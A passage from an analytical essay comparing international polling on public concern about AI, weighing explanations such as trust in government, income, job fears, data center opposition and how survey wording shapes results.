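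Trusting the government may make people worry less about AI, but liking AI may also make them think there is little to regulate and that any government could manage it. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were also more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans trusted it, compared with 36% of Democrats. If trust in government strongly reduced concern about AI, a change of government should make the new government's supporters less worried about the technology and its opponents more worried. A pollster could test this by interviewing the same people before and after an election.

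The polling company Ipsos (2026), in its annual AI Monitor, calls the United States an outlier because Americans combine low trust with high nervousness. The previous edition compared how nervous people in each country were with how much they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and Ipsos now describes that trust as one component of the tension. That description also fits Pew's results reasonably well. Low trust partly explains American, Greek and Brazilian concern, but it doesn't explain why Australians are so worried or why South Koreans are so calm.

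### Income and how much people have heard about AI

In Pew's 2025 survey, the median share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 31% in the nine middle-income ones. Within the high-income group, the share ranged from 16% to 50%, so Economics Observatory overstates the pattern when it concludes from the survey that richer countries are consistently more pessimistic. Part of the five-point gap may also reflect people who had never heard of AI and so gave no answer.

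Newer surveys strengthen the case that income matters. Between February and June 2026, Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) reports that concerns about AI are especially common in high-income countries. The median share who were mainly concerned was 37%, and 41% were equally concerned and excited, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026). The median for those mainly concerned had been 34% a year earlier, but Pew had added countries, so the change doesn't show that people in any particular country became more worried.

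The most concerned publics were largely the same as in 2025. The Russian news site APN puts concern at 53% in Australia, 52% in the United States and Brazil, and 50% in Canada. Each figure is two to five points higher than the year before, though most of these rises are small enough to be sampling error. According to APN, concern has grown mainly among young people, most visibly in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. In the United States, however, concern has hardly changed since 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

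More people were mainly excited than mainly concerned in five countries: Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh. These countries have little in common, and only Israel and South Korea are rich. It would be misleading to call Bangladesh enthusiastic, because only 10% of people there were mainly excited. Even fewer were mainly concerned, so at least four in five either felt both equally or gave no answer.

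Moira Fagan, one of the Pew researchers, suggests that greater awareness of AI may help explain why people in richer countries worry about it more. According to The News International, she says they are more likely to have heard or read a lot about AI, and that greater awareness goes with a stronger belief that it will eliminate jobs. The link between income and awareness is well established. In 2025, the correlation between a country's income per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81. That share was 47% in the United States, 14% in India and 12% in Kenya.

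AI use also differs by country. The United Nations Development Programme surveyed more than 21,000 people in 21 countries, which it grouped by human development, a measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. According to Tech Brew's *UN report finds gaps in global AI use and attitudes* (2025), 14.4% of people in the less developed countries had used AI for health, education or work in the past month, compared with 23.6% in the next group up, which includes China. People in the richest countries used AI more but may have trusted it less.

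If people become hostile as they learn about AI, calm in poorer countries may be temporary, and concern in India will rise as more Indians read about AI and use it. That rise would fit the technology view, because people would dislike AI more once they knew what it did. It would also fit the rollout view if what they learned was mostly about layoffs. But both versions are hard to reconcile with Japan and Germany, where more than half of people had heard a lot about AI in 2025, a larger share than in the United States, and fewer than a third were mainly concerned.

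### South Korea's fears

South Korea is the most useful single case because people there expect many of the same harms that Krugman and Sun blame for American hostility. In a survey released on 3 December 2026, a government-funded research institute and its partners asked 2,067 South Koreans what an AI transformation would bring. IANS's *AI transition to benefit S. Korean economy* (2026) gives the results:

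| Expected result of an AI transformation | Share of South Koreans |
|---|---|
| The national economy will grow | 65.7% |
| Quality of life will improve for me and my family | 41.1% |
| My household's finances will improve | 24.5% |
| The gap in wealth and pay may widen | 71.1% |

Young people worry about work in particular. More than half of young job seekers and workers think AI is likely to replace or reduce the jobs they want (Park, 2026, *Young people expect AI to replace desired jobs within 5 years*).

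Expecting AI to benefit other people does not seem to be enough to make someone hostile to it, since South Koreans are among the most likely to expect this but are not among the most hostile. In Pew's 2026 survey, 76% of people in both South Korea and Australia expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but 53% of Australians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with fewer than 21% of South Koreans.

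Supporters of the national-circumstances view can explain this in the same way as Chinese optimism. Many older South Koreans watched their country go from poverty to wealth, largely by making and exporting technology, so they have reason to think the country needs AI even if their own household gains little. Supporters of the rollout view can rightly point out that South Korean companies make many of the memory chips that AI systems run on, so South Korea keeps more of the profits than Australia does. But most South Koreans don't expect the profits to reach them. The rollout view would therefore have to hold that people are content when their country benefits, which is close to what the national-circumstances view already claims.

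South Koreans aren't enthusiastic either. In 2025, 61% said they were equally concerned and excited, the largest share in any country surveyed. Some may simply have preferred the middle answer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because more South Koreans leaned towards excitement (22%) than concern (16%). In the United States, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by five to one.

### Why Gallup found optimism and Pew found concern

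Another large poll, by Gallup, appears to contradict Pew's. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports more optimism than concern across 37 countries, although worry was high in Western countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, people who were mainly excited were not the largest group in any country, and their share never exceeded three in ten.

Much of the difference probably comes from how Pew's question handles mixed feelings. Anyone who is both hopeful and worried can choose "equally concerned and excited", and 42% of people in the median country did. A researcher can treat that group in two ways:

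- **Leave it out:** excited people outnumber concerned people in 2 of the 25 countries, Israel and South Korea.
- **Count it as favorable:** people who are at least as excited as they are concerned outnumber the mainly concerned in 22 of the 25. The exceptions are the United States, Italy and Brazil.

The same answers can therefore make public opinion look pessimistic or optimistic, depending on how a pollster counts people who feel both ways. Without a middle option, many of them would have to pick a side, and most people who think AI has more benefits than drawbacks would probably call themselves optimistic even if it also worried them.

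The choice of words also matters, because a person can be optimistic about AI without being excited by it. YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets* reports how people felt about AI's growing role over the next decade. Overall, 22% said they were cautious, 17% concerned, 16% optimistic and 7% excited. Concerned people outnumbered excited people by more than two to one but were about level with optimistic people. If Pew had asked about optimism instead of excitement, its results might have looked more like Gallup's.

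Question wording can change how countries rank. In YouGov's survey, France had the largest share of concerned people (27%), just ahead of the United States (26%). In Pew's, France was 15 points below the United States. French respondents were also among the most likely to choose "cautious" in YouGov's survey, while half of them chose the middle answer in Pew's. These results suggest that small differences in rank are unreliable, so the argument that American capitalism makes people unusually hostile needs evidence from more than one question. The United States does stand out on most of them, including the ones Ipsos asked.

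Ipsos asks about good and bad reactions separately, so people with mixed feelings can report both. In Singapore, 58% of people told Ipsos in both 2025 and 2026 that they felt anxious about AI, according to the country's accountancy institute, ISCA. Yet people in Singapore, like those in China, Indonesia and Thailand, had more positive expectations about AI's effect on jobs than people in the United States and the EU. Singaporeans' anxiety doesn't amount to opposition, and many of them would presumably choose Pew's middle answer.

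### Why country averages cannot show people's reasons

These comparisons can show that worried countries tend to share traits such as low trust in government, but not that the people who lack trust are the ones who worry, let alone that one attitude causes the other. Assuming that a pattern among countries also holds among individuals is called the ecological fallacy.

A correlation across countries can even run in the opposite direction from the correlation among individuals. Suppose two countries each have 100 people, some of whom have heard a lot about AI.

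| Country | Heard a lot | Mainly concerned among them | Heard little | Mainly concerned among them | Total concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 12 (60%) | 52 |
| B | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 16 (20%) | 18 |

In both countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are ten points less likely to be concerned than others in the same country. But Country A has far more of these people, and 52% of its population is concerned, compared with 18% in the other country. That gap would come from something else that differs between the countries and affects everyone in them, whatever they have heard. Someone who saw only the national totals might wrongly conclude that hearing about AI makes people worry.

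Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, concern tended to be somewhat higher where more people had heard a lot about AI, with a correlation of nearly 0.4. But within many countries, people who had heard a lot were more likely to be mainly excited. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. The pattern within countries counts against the idea that information about AI makes people hostile, although people who already like AI may also choose to read more about it.

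Income shows the same reversal. Rich countries tend to be more worried than poor ones, but Ipsos found that people with higher incomes were the least nervous about AI, the most positive and the most likely to use it. So the concern in rich countries can't simply come from being well off. It may come from living where many people have office jobs that AI could do, the news covers AI constantly, or living standards have stopped rising quickly. Each of these would affect people at every income level, and Ipsos found that more than a third of people in each income group were concerned that AI would replace their own job within five years.

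Surveying more countries would help only a little. Countries differ in hundreds of ways, and these differences tend to be correlated. Rich countries, for example, also have older, better-informed populations and more office workers. With 25 or 37 countries, a researcher can usually find several measures that fit the pattern of concern about equally well, and no statistical method can reliably choose among them. Related countries also influence each other, so the four English-speaking countries among the most worried provide less evidence than four unrelated countries would.

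Two countries can also have the same level of concern for different reasons. Half of Italians and half of Americans are mainly concerned about AI, but the survey question doesn't show whether they are concerned about the same thing. Americans might be thinking mostly of layoffs, and Italians of faked videos or their children's schoolwork. Strict rules and job protection could then be removing one reason for concern in Italy, as the rollout view predicts, while another reason keeps overall concern as high as in the United States. Pollsters can find out only by asking people in both countries what bothers them.

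## What people in the wary countries say they object to

Most of the detailed polling on why people dislike AI comes from the United States. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021 but no higher than in 2023.

The overall share of people who are mainly concerned about AI has held steady since 2023, but younger and older people have moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Fear for jobs may explain the rise among younger adults, since many are looking for work and 73% of adults under 30 now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024. It can't explain the fall among people aged 50 to 64, who are about as likely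 to expect job losses (72%). Their concern may have fallen because many hope to retire before AI reaches their own jobs.

The overall negativity doesn't depend on Pew's wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different questions, and in every one more Americans were negative about AI than positive. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, and in each survey only 9% gave a positive one. Quinnipiac University found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. In an Ipsos survey for ABC News and The Washington Post, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. Universities, news organizations and the charity behind Pew sponsored these surveys, so the results don't come from polling by AI companies or their opponents.

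Roser used only surveys with random samples and left out opt-in polls, which anyone can join. Opt-in polls can be badly wrong: in one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% did. Some of the most quoted figures on people's reasons, including those from the largest survey of Americans' fears about AI, come from an opt-in panel.

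### Why job loss comes first in one survey and fifth in another

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, commissioned that survey from YouGov, which questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents chose the harms that concerned them personally from a list of 20 and rated how worried they were. Job loss was the most common worry, with 64% at least somewhat worried, followed by losing the ability to think for oneself (56%) and misinformation (52%).

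In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 1,515 people who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to give their main reason in their own words. Researchers sorted the answers into categories, and job loss ranked fifth, at 9%.

| Reason | Pew, own words | Anthropic, from a list | View it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human abilities and connections | 27% | 56% | Technology |
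| False or inaccurate information | 18% | 52% | Technology |
| Loss of human control over AI | 17% | – | Technology |
| Crime and other misuse | 11% | – | Technology |
| Job loss | 9% | 64% | Rollout |
| Distrust of technology companies | 2% | – | Rollout |
| Inequality | 2% | – | Rollout |
| Harm to the environment | 2% | – | Rollout |

A dash means Anthropic's summary gives no figure. Anthropic's items are narrower than Pew's categories, and the 56%, for example, covers only dependence on AI for thinking. In Pew's column, respondents mentioned reasons that fit the technology view nearly five times as often as reasons that fit the rollout view.

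Some answers could go in either group. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* illustrates the fear of losing control with a man in his sixties who wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI". His complaint was at least as much about regulation as about the technology. But even if every answer about control counted toward the rollout view, the technology view would still have more mentions per hundred respondents, 56 compared with 32.

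The question format probably explains most of the difference in how often people cited job loss. A list reminds people of harms they hadn't been thinking about, and ticking one more box takes little effort. People answering an open question give whatever comes to mind first, which may be something they recently read. The questions also differed in subject, since Pew asked about risks to society and Anthropic about personal concerns. A change in opinion between June and December can't account for much of a 55-point difference. Even on a list, job loss isn't always the most common concern. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in which more than 70% were concerned about job loss, but another item on the list worried more people.

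Pew's answers are the better evidence of what people object to, because they come from a random sample and nobody suggested the reasons to respondents. They are still only what people wrote in a survey box, and 16% wrote nothing. Comparing the United States with Italy or Germany would require using the same format in both countries, because changing the format was enough to move job loss from fifth place to first among Americans.

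Both kinds of complaint are growing. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on an October 2026 Pew survey of 5,273 adults. The shares who expect AI to harm the environment and to harm schools have both risen sharply, mainly because young adults have become more worried.

### Fears about other people's jobs and minds

People who fear that AI will eliminate jobs often don't expect to lose their own. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, but workers didn't think theirs would be among them. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Daily users may worry less because they have learned what the systems can't do. They may also have been more optimistic to begin with, or have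 jobs in which AI helps them.

This fits poorly with the rollout view. If Ruth, the claims handler in Ohio, thinks her job is safe but worries about her nephew's, a guarantee from her own employer would not reduce her fear. Only a policy covering the whole labor market would help, and only if she trusted it.

People also seem to fear dependence on AI mostly for others, or for the future. When Anthropic asked how disruptive it would be if AI became unavailable tomorrow, only about a fifth of those who worried about dependence expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. This suggests that people who worry about dependence tend to rely on AI less. Teachers, who are well placed to see what AI does to other people's work, were the second most worried occupation, after people in arts and design.

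The survey also found that nearly half of respondents wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs, even for research and data analysis, the tasks people thought AI did best. This fits the view that people oppose the technology itself. But people were more willing to accept AI for tasks they thought it did well, so many of them would presumably accept more of it as it improved.

### Distrust of companies and of government

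Only 15% of Anthropic's respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. Anthropic paid for the survey and published a result that reflects badly on itself, which makes the figure easier to believe. Anthropic is less neutral about remedies, since the same announcement promotes its own policy proposals.

The 15% is weaker support for the rollout view than it looks on its own, because most other institutions scored almost as low. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, and state and local governments got 19%. Only independent experts stood out, with 43%. Gottfried and colleagues found the same pattern in Pew's random sample, where 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.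 Americans who dislike how companies deploy AI generally don't expect the state to do better.

In Anthropic's survey, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. When asked to pick the three steps that would do most to make AI serve humanity, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm, 44% chose putting safety before growth, and 27% chose slowing development. The two most popular answers would change the terms on which companies deploy AI without stopping it. Ezra Klein made a similar point when he amended a remark by Ted Chiang to say that people fear nobody can regulate capitalism.

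The change of US government in January 2025 was a rough test of whether trust in the state reduces concern about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government's regulation of AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats, a 29-point shift in the gap between the parties. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned about AI, according to Roser. Democrats were more concerned, as the national-circumstances view predicts, but unless Republicans had been far more worried than Democrats in 2024, the gap in concern shifted much less than the gap in trust.

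The parties differ more on how serious AI's risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September poll with The Economist, reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call them very serious. Democrats may be reacting to the companies as well as the government, since their distrust of AI companies rose by six points over those two years while Republicans' fell by seven.

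Many young Americans distrust the executives of AI companies personally. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), a CNBC poll of Americans aged 18 to 34 found that more than three in four didn't trust Dario Amodei of Anthropic to act responsibly with AI. About 70% distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Few of them can have formed their opinion of Amodei by using Anthropic's Claude, because Gottfried and colleagues found that 6% of adults use it, compared with 44% who use ChatGPT. Young people may be judging Amodei by his predictions about office jobs, or they may distrust anyone who runs an AI company.

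### Fears that AI is too fast or could destroy humanity

In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the survey organization NORC (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In February, Pew had found that 63% thought AI was advancing too fast and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

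These answers don't clearly support either view. The speed of development is partly a commercial decision, and some people may want a slower pace so that they have time to retrain or governments have time to pass laws. Others may want it because they think AI is dangerous however it is sold or deployed.

A question about human extinction is less ambiguous, because extinction would be just as bad whether a company or a public laboratory built the system. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Also in September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Roser).

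These numbers are large enough to cast doubt on the idea that Americans mind only about jobs and electricity bills. But they don't show how much the fear matters to people, since someone who puts the chance at 1% can truthfully call it a real possibility. When Pew asked an open-ended question about reasons in June 2025, 9% of those who saw high risks mentioned AI taking over, though more might say so now. Anthropic's respondents mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Politico's respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, so many who see a chance of extinction would accept it to stay ahead.

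### What the data center votes show

Data centers are the part of AI that Americans can most easily vote against. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centers on nearly all the local measures to restrict them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

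National polls show the same pattern. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centers in their own communities. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) cites opposition of 75% from the energy news site Heatmap and 70% from a July Fox News poll. Opponents in the Fox poll gave energy and water as their main reasons, and far fewer cited dislike of AI.

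In one survey, 71% of Americans opposed a local data center, and in another, 52% were mainly concerned about AI. Taken together, these figures imply that at least 19% of adults oppose a data center without being mainly concerned about the technology. This is only approximate because the surveys are different, but it is good evidence that some opposition is about costs and not about what AI does.

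The votes therefore support the rollout view, but less broadly than they seem to. People also fight landfills, prisons and power lines near their homes, which doesn't mean they oppose waste disposal, imprisonment or electricity. The places that voted were also not typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where someone has already organized against a project. A vote to restrict construction also doesn't show what would have changed the voters' minds. Some might have accepted a project in return for lower electricity bills, while others, perhaps including the residents who booed in Indiana, would have refused any offer.

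Fox's figures may also understate opposition to AI itself. Local planning boards generally have to base their decisions on matters such as noise, traffic and water, so residents who simply dislike AI soon learn to object on those grounds. For people who want to stop AI, a local ballot on a data center may be their only chance to vote on the technology.

### Whether foreign accounts stirred up the opposition

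Some supporters of the industry say foreign actors are partly behind the opposition. Michigan Public reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed "foreign-sourced dark money". The fund manager Gavin Baker said it was starting to look as if the Chinese Communist Party was funding a campaign. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that pro-AI groups think China and its proxies are behind a barrage of bot messages on social media. If they were right, the votes and polls would be weaker evidence of what Americans object to.

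The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a television investor backing a huge data center in Utah, who said that two local organizations were working for the Chinese government. One of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, says he claimed the Chinese Communist Party was funneling millions of dollars to it. The public broadcaster NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary later agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its planned size, after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

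A Chinese influence operation did target the US debate over AI, but it was small. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. Their operators probably worked for a private Chinese firm with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans on X and posted comments and comic strips that blamed data centers for higher electricity prices, often with links to real news stories. Most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts.

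OpenAI's finding that the campaign failed is fairly credible, because the company needs data centers and would benefit if the public thought opponents of data centers were foreign agents. But OpenAI can see only the operators who use ChatGPT. It reports that China's strategy for such campaigns emphasizes Chinese models that run on the operators' own computers, and it could miss a campaign that used them.

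Researchers who looked more widely also found little sign of an effect. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much," and said China's bot networks weren't posting much about data centers. The security company Alethea makes the best case that foreign activity is substantial, in *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026). Alethea counted about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026. It also found that people in Bangladesh ran Facebook groups with names such as "Life in Oklahoma" and filled them with AI-generated images.

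Even so, 700 mentions come to about four a day across the state media of three countries. Alethea's main example of fabricated stories about a particular site concerns a data center in Armenia. The company also says foreign states did not create the American grievance. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, likewise writes that China is exploiting concerns Americans already had about electricity, water and who benefits. Masley, in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, calls China's effect negligible so far.

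None of these sources measured whether foreign posts changed the minds of people who saw them. A small effect is possible, but a large one is very unlikely because the posts investigators found had almost no audience. The domestic campaign is much bigger. Fortune (2026) reports that Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the civil rights organization NAACP are backing a coalition of 500 groups against unrestricted construction. Most of the rise in Americans' concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023, long before the activity OpenAI and Alethea describe.

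### Why stated reasons may come after the dislike

People can be sincere about their reasons and still be wrong about them. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favored the one on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned the position.

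People may explain their views on AI in the same way. Suppose Ruth felt uneasy the first time a machine rejected a claim. When a pollster asks for her main reason, she looks for one that sounds sensible, remembers an article about water use and says "water", which the pollster records as an environmental objection. The error can also go the other way. Her colleague may be angry that the company kept the savings, but find it more dignified to talk about human creativity. Proponents of the rollout view or the technology view therefore cannot assume that every stated reason hides the motive they favor.

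In Pew's results, people who rated AI's risks as high most often explained that it erodes human abilities and connections (27%). A separate group who rated its benefits as low also gave this reason most often (32%). These are different judgments, since a person could believe that AI is both useful and dangerous. The reason may be the most common in both groups because it is a real cause of both opinions, or because people who dislike AI have learned to give it.

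In another set of questions, Pew asked respondents to imagine enjoying or benefiting from something and then finding out that AI had been involved, instead of asking for their reasons.

| What people imagined | More negative once they know | More positive once they know |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate's speech they liked | 71% | 3% |
| A news article they learned a lot from | 56% | 7% |
| A painting they really liked | 49% | 3% |
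| A promising treatment from their doctor | 45% | 13% |
| A song they really liked | 38% | 3% |

The 49% object to AI having made the painting, not to a flaw they noticed, since the painting looks the same before and after they learn AI made it. This is some of the best evidence that many people react to AI first and look for faults later. But the questions don't show what about AI they are reacting to. Some respondents may have thought of a painter who lost a commission, and Pew didn't tell them that the artist had been paid or that a public body owned the system. Respondents were also predicting their reactions, and they may mind less when the treatment works.

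Researchers can test whether a stated reason matters by removing it and seeing whether opposition falls. Washington Examiner's *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement*, which otherwise defends the industry, mentions a book that overstated a data center's water use by a factor of roughly a thousand because of a units mistake, which its author later corrected. Researchers could give the corrected figure to a random half of the people who say they oppose data centers because of water. Water was a real reason if those people became more willing to accept a data center, but probably wasn't if they started objecting to noise instead.

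## Whether jobs and the sharing of gains change support

Researchers can test the fear of losing jobs in the same way, by checking whether people object less to AI that eliminates fewer jobs. The rollout view predicts that they will, and that sharing the profits will also reduce opposition. These are separate claims, since a company can keep all its staff and give every saving to shareholders, or dismiss half its staff and pay those workers well for leaving. Experiments support the claim about jobs fairly well, but very few have come close to testing the claim about profits.

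### What people expect AI to do to jobs and inequality

In a 37-country survey published in September 2026, Pew asked people how AI would affect the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years. In 34 of the countries, people who expected fewer jobs outnumbered those who expected more, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). In the median country, 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more, 13% expected little difference and 25% weren't sure. In the US, 71% expected fewer jobs, the third-highest share.

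APN reports that in every country surveyed, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. In most countries, no more than 10% thought the gap would narrow. The highest share was 24%, in Pakistan.

| Country | Expect fewer jobs | Expect a wider gap between rich and poor | More concerned than excited about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 76% | 54% | under 21% |
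| Australia | 76% | 52% | 53% |
| United States | 71% | 46% | 52% |
| Canada | 61% | 41% | 50% |

South Koreans again have strong fears about job losses but show little hostility to AI. Brazilians are as concerned about AI as Americans, at 52%, but Brazil is not among the seven countries where people were most likely to expect job losses. So hostility to AI and unusual worry about jobs don't always occur together.

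Job fears in the United States have risen too little to test the rollout view, though the trend may look like further evidence against it. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who expect fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, while the share who were mainly concerned about AI rose only from 51% to 52%. If people who expect job losses were 30 points more likely than others to be mainly concerned, a seven-point rise in job fears would add only about two points to overall concern, and a poll can't reliably distinguish a two-point rise from a one-point rise.

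Australian opinion has moved further. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports that 65% of Australians told the Lowy Institute, a think tank, that AI's risks to society outweigh its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Fear for jobs may have caused some of the increase, but Pew first asked Australians its jobs question in 2026, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

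China was not among the 36 countries outside the United States that the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed in spring. The nearest comparisons come from the S&P Global and Edelman polls. People in China and the United States were about equally likely to think AI might replace their jobs, but people in China were 40 points more likely to expect generative AI to reduce poverty and narrow the income gap.

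On these figures, the two publics disagree much more about who will gain from AI than about whether it threatens their jobs. This is the best polling evidence for the idea that people mind how the gains are shared, but it isn't conclusive. South Korea is an obvious exception, and a general liking for AI may influence people's answers.

### Why people who expect job losses can still welcome AI

Gallup's more optimistic survey, released less than a week after Pew's, found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The two surveys may not have covered the same countries, but unless their lists barely overlap, people in many places expect AI to eliminate jobs and still feel positive about it.

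Part of the explanation is that people in other countries, like Americans, often expect others to lose their jobs rather than themselves. Gallup International, which is separate from Gallup, surveyed more than 60,000 people in 61 countries between October 2025 and January 2026. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports that 36% were worried AI could replace their own job. That is lower than the 46% who expected fewer jobs in Pew's median country, although the questions and countries differ.

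Many people also have no job for AI to take. In Pakistan, only 13% were worried about losing their job to AI, but 52% did no paid work and nearly 26% couldn't or wouldn't answer. More than half of the rest were worried. Low figures in poorer countries can therefore hide a good deal of fear among people with jobs. Pew's results have a similar problem, since "not sure" was the most common answer about jobs in Thailand and the Philippines.

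People may also think AI is worth having and want government policies to deal with the consequences. In South Korea's December 2026 survey, most people expected economic growth but few expected to be better off themselves. The results led to two demands for such policies, neither of which requires less AI. According to IANS, a researcher at the institute behind the survey called for measures to make sure that AI benefits wages and the employment safety net. *국민 66% “AI로 韓 경제 성장할 것”* (이, 2026) also reports a call for institutions that would distribute the proceeds of growth across society.

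The measured effects of AI on employment are so far much smaller than the losses people expect, and they mostly concern young people. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it detected no fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

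A 23-year-old looking for office work therefore has some reason to worry, while most older workers are reacting to predicted job losses. Those predictions could prove right, since Pew asked about the next 20 years. But most people who fear for jobs have not lost one to AI, so an employer's guarantee would have to change what they expect to happen.

### An experiment on banning algorithms in five countries

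Polls can't show whether fear for jobs causes opposition or merely accompanies it. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, addressed this with a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of each option. In 2019, 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, India and China each saw five pairs of imaginary algorithms and chose which one in each pair the government should prohibit. The experiment used "algorithm" as shorthand for all kinds of AI.

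Seven features varied:

- **Unemployment:** whether people like the respondent faced a risk of losing their jobs, from none to high.
- **New jobs:** whether the algorithm created any, and for which kinds of occupation.
- **Privacy:** whether it passed on personal data without consent, with consent, or only as the user chose.
- **Transparency:** whether it was easy, hard or impossible to understand.
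- **Discrimination:** how far it treated social groups unequally.
- **Choices:** whether it had to weigh humans against things such as money.
- **Setting:** where it would operate, such as in factories or the justice system.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much four of these features changed the chance that respondents would ban an algorithm. Each row compares an algorithm that has the feature with one that doesn't.

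| Feature | Germany | UK | Chile | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| New jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −7 | −13 |
| Data passed on without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +8 | +9 |
| Discrimination | +17 | +10 | +9 | +2 | +4 |

India's unemployment figure is for a "somewhat high" risk. The effects of discrimination in India and China, and of privacy in Chile, are too small to distinguish from zero.

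Jobs affected support in all five countries. Because the computer set each feature independently, respondents can't have been reacting to another listed fault that tended to accompany job losses. This is the best experimental evidence that people object to AI partly because of its effect on employment. New jobs raised support as much in China as in Germany, so caring less about work probably doesn't explain why people in China are calmer about AI.

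The countries differed more on what Ehret calls normative features, such as privacy and discrimination, than on jobs. As a rough comparison, the two job effects add up to 28 points in Germany, against 39 for data and discrimination combined. The same totals are 25 and 24 in the UK, 20 and 6 in Chile, 14 and 10 in India, and 20 and 13 in China. Jobs therefore counted for more in Chile, India and China, about the same in the UK, and less in Germany. Including transparency with data and discrimination would raise that total in Germany, the UK and Chile, where respondents minded more than those in India and China when nobody could understand an algorithm.

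Ehret had expected something like this, based on a theory that people in rich societies give more weight to non-material values. The result fits the national-circumstances view quite well, since people in different countries weighed the same algorithms differently. But the agreement on jobs is just as striking, and that view explains it less well.

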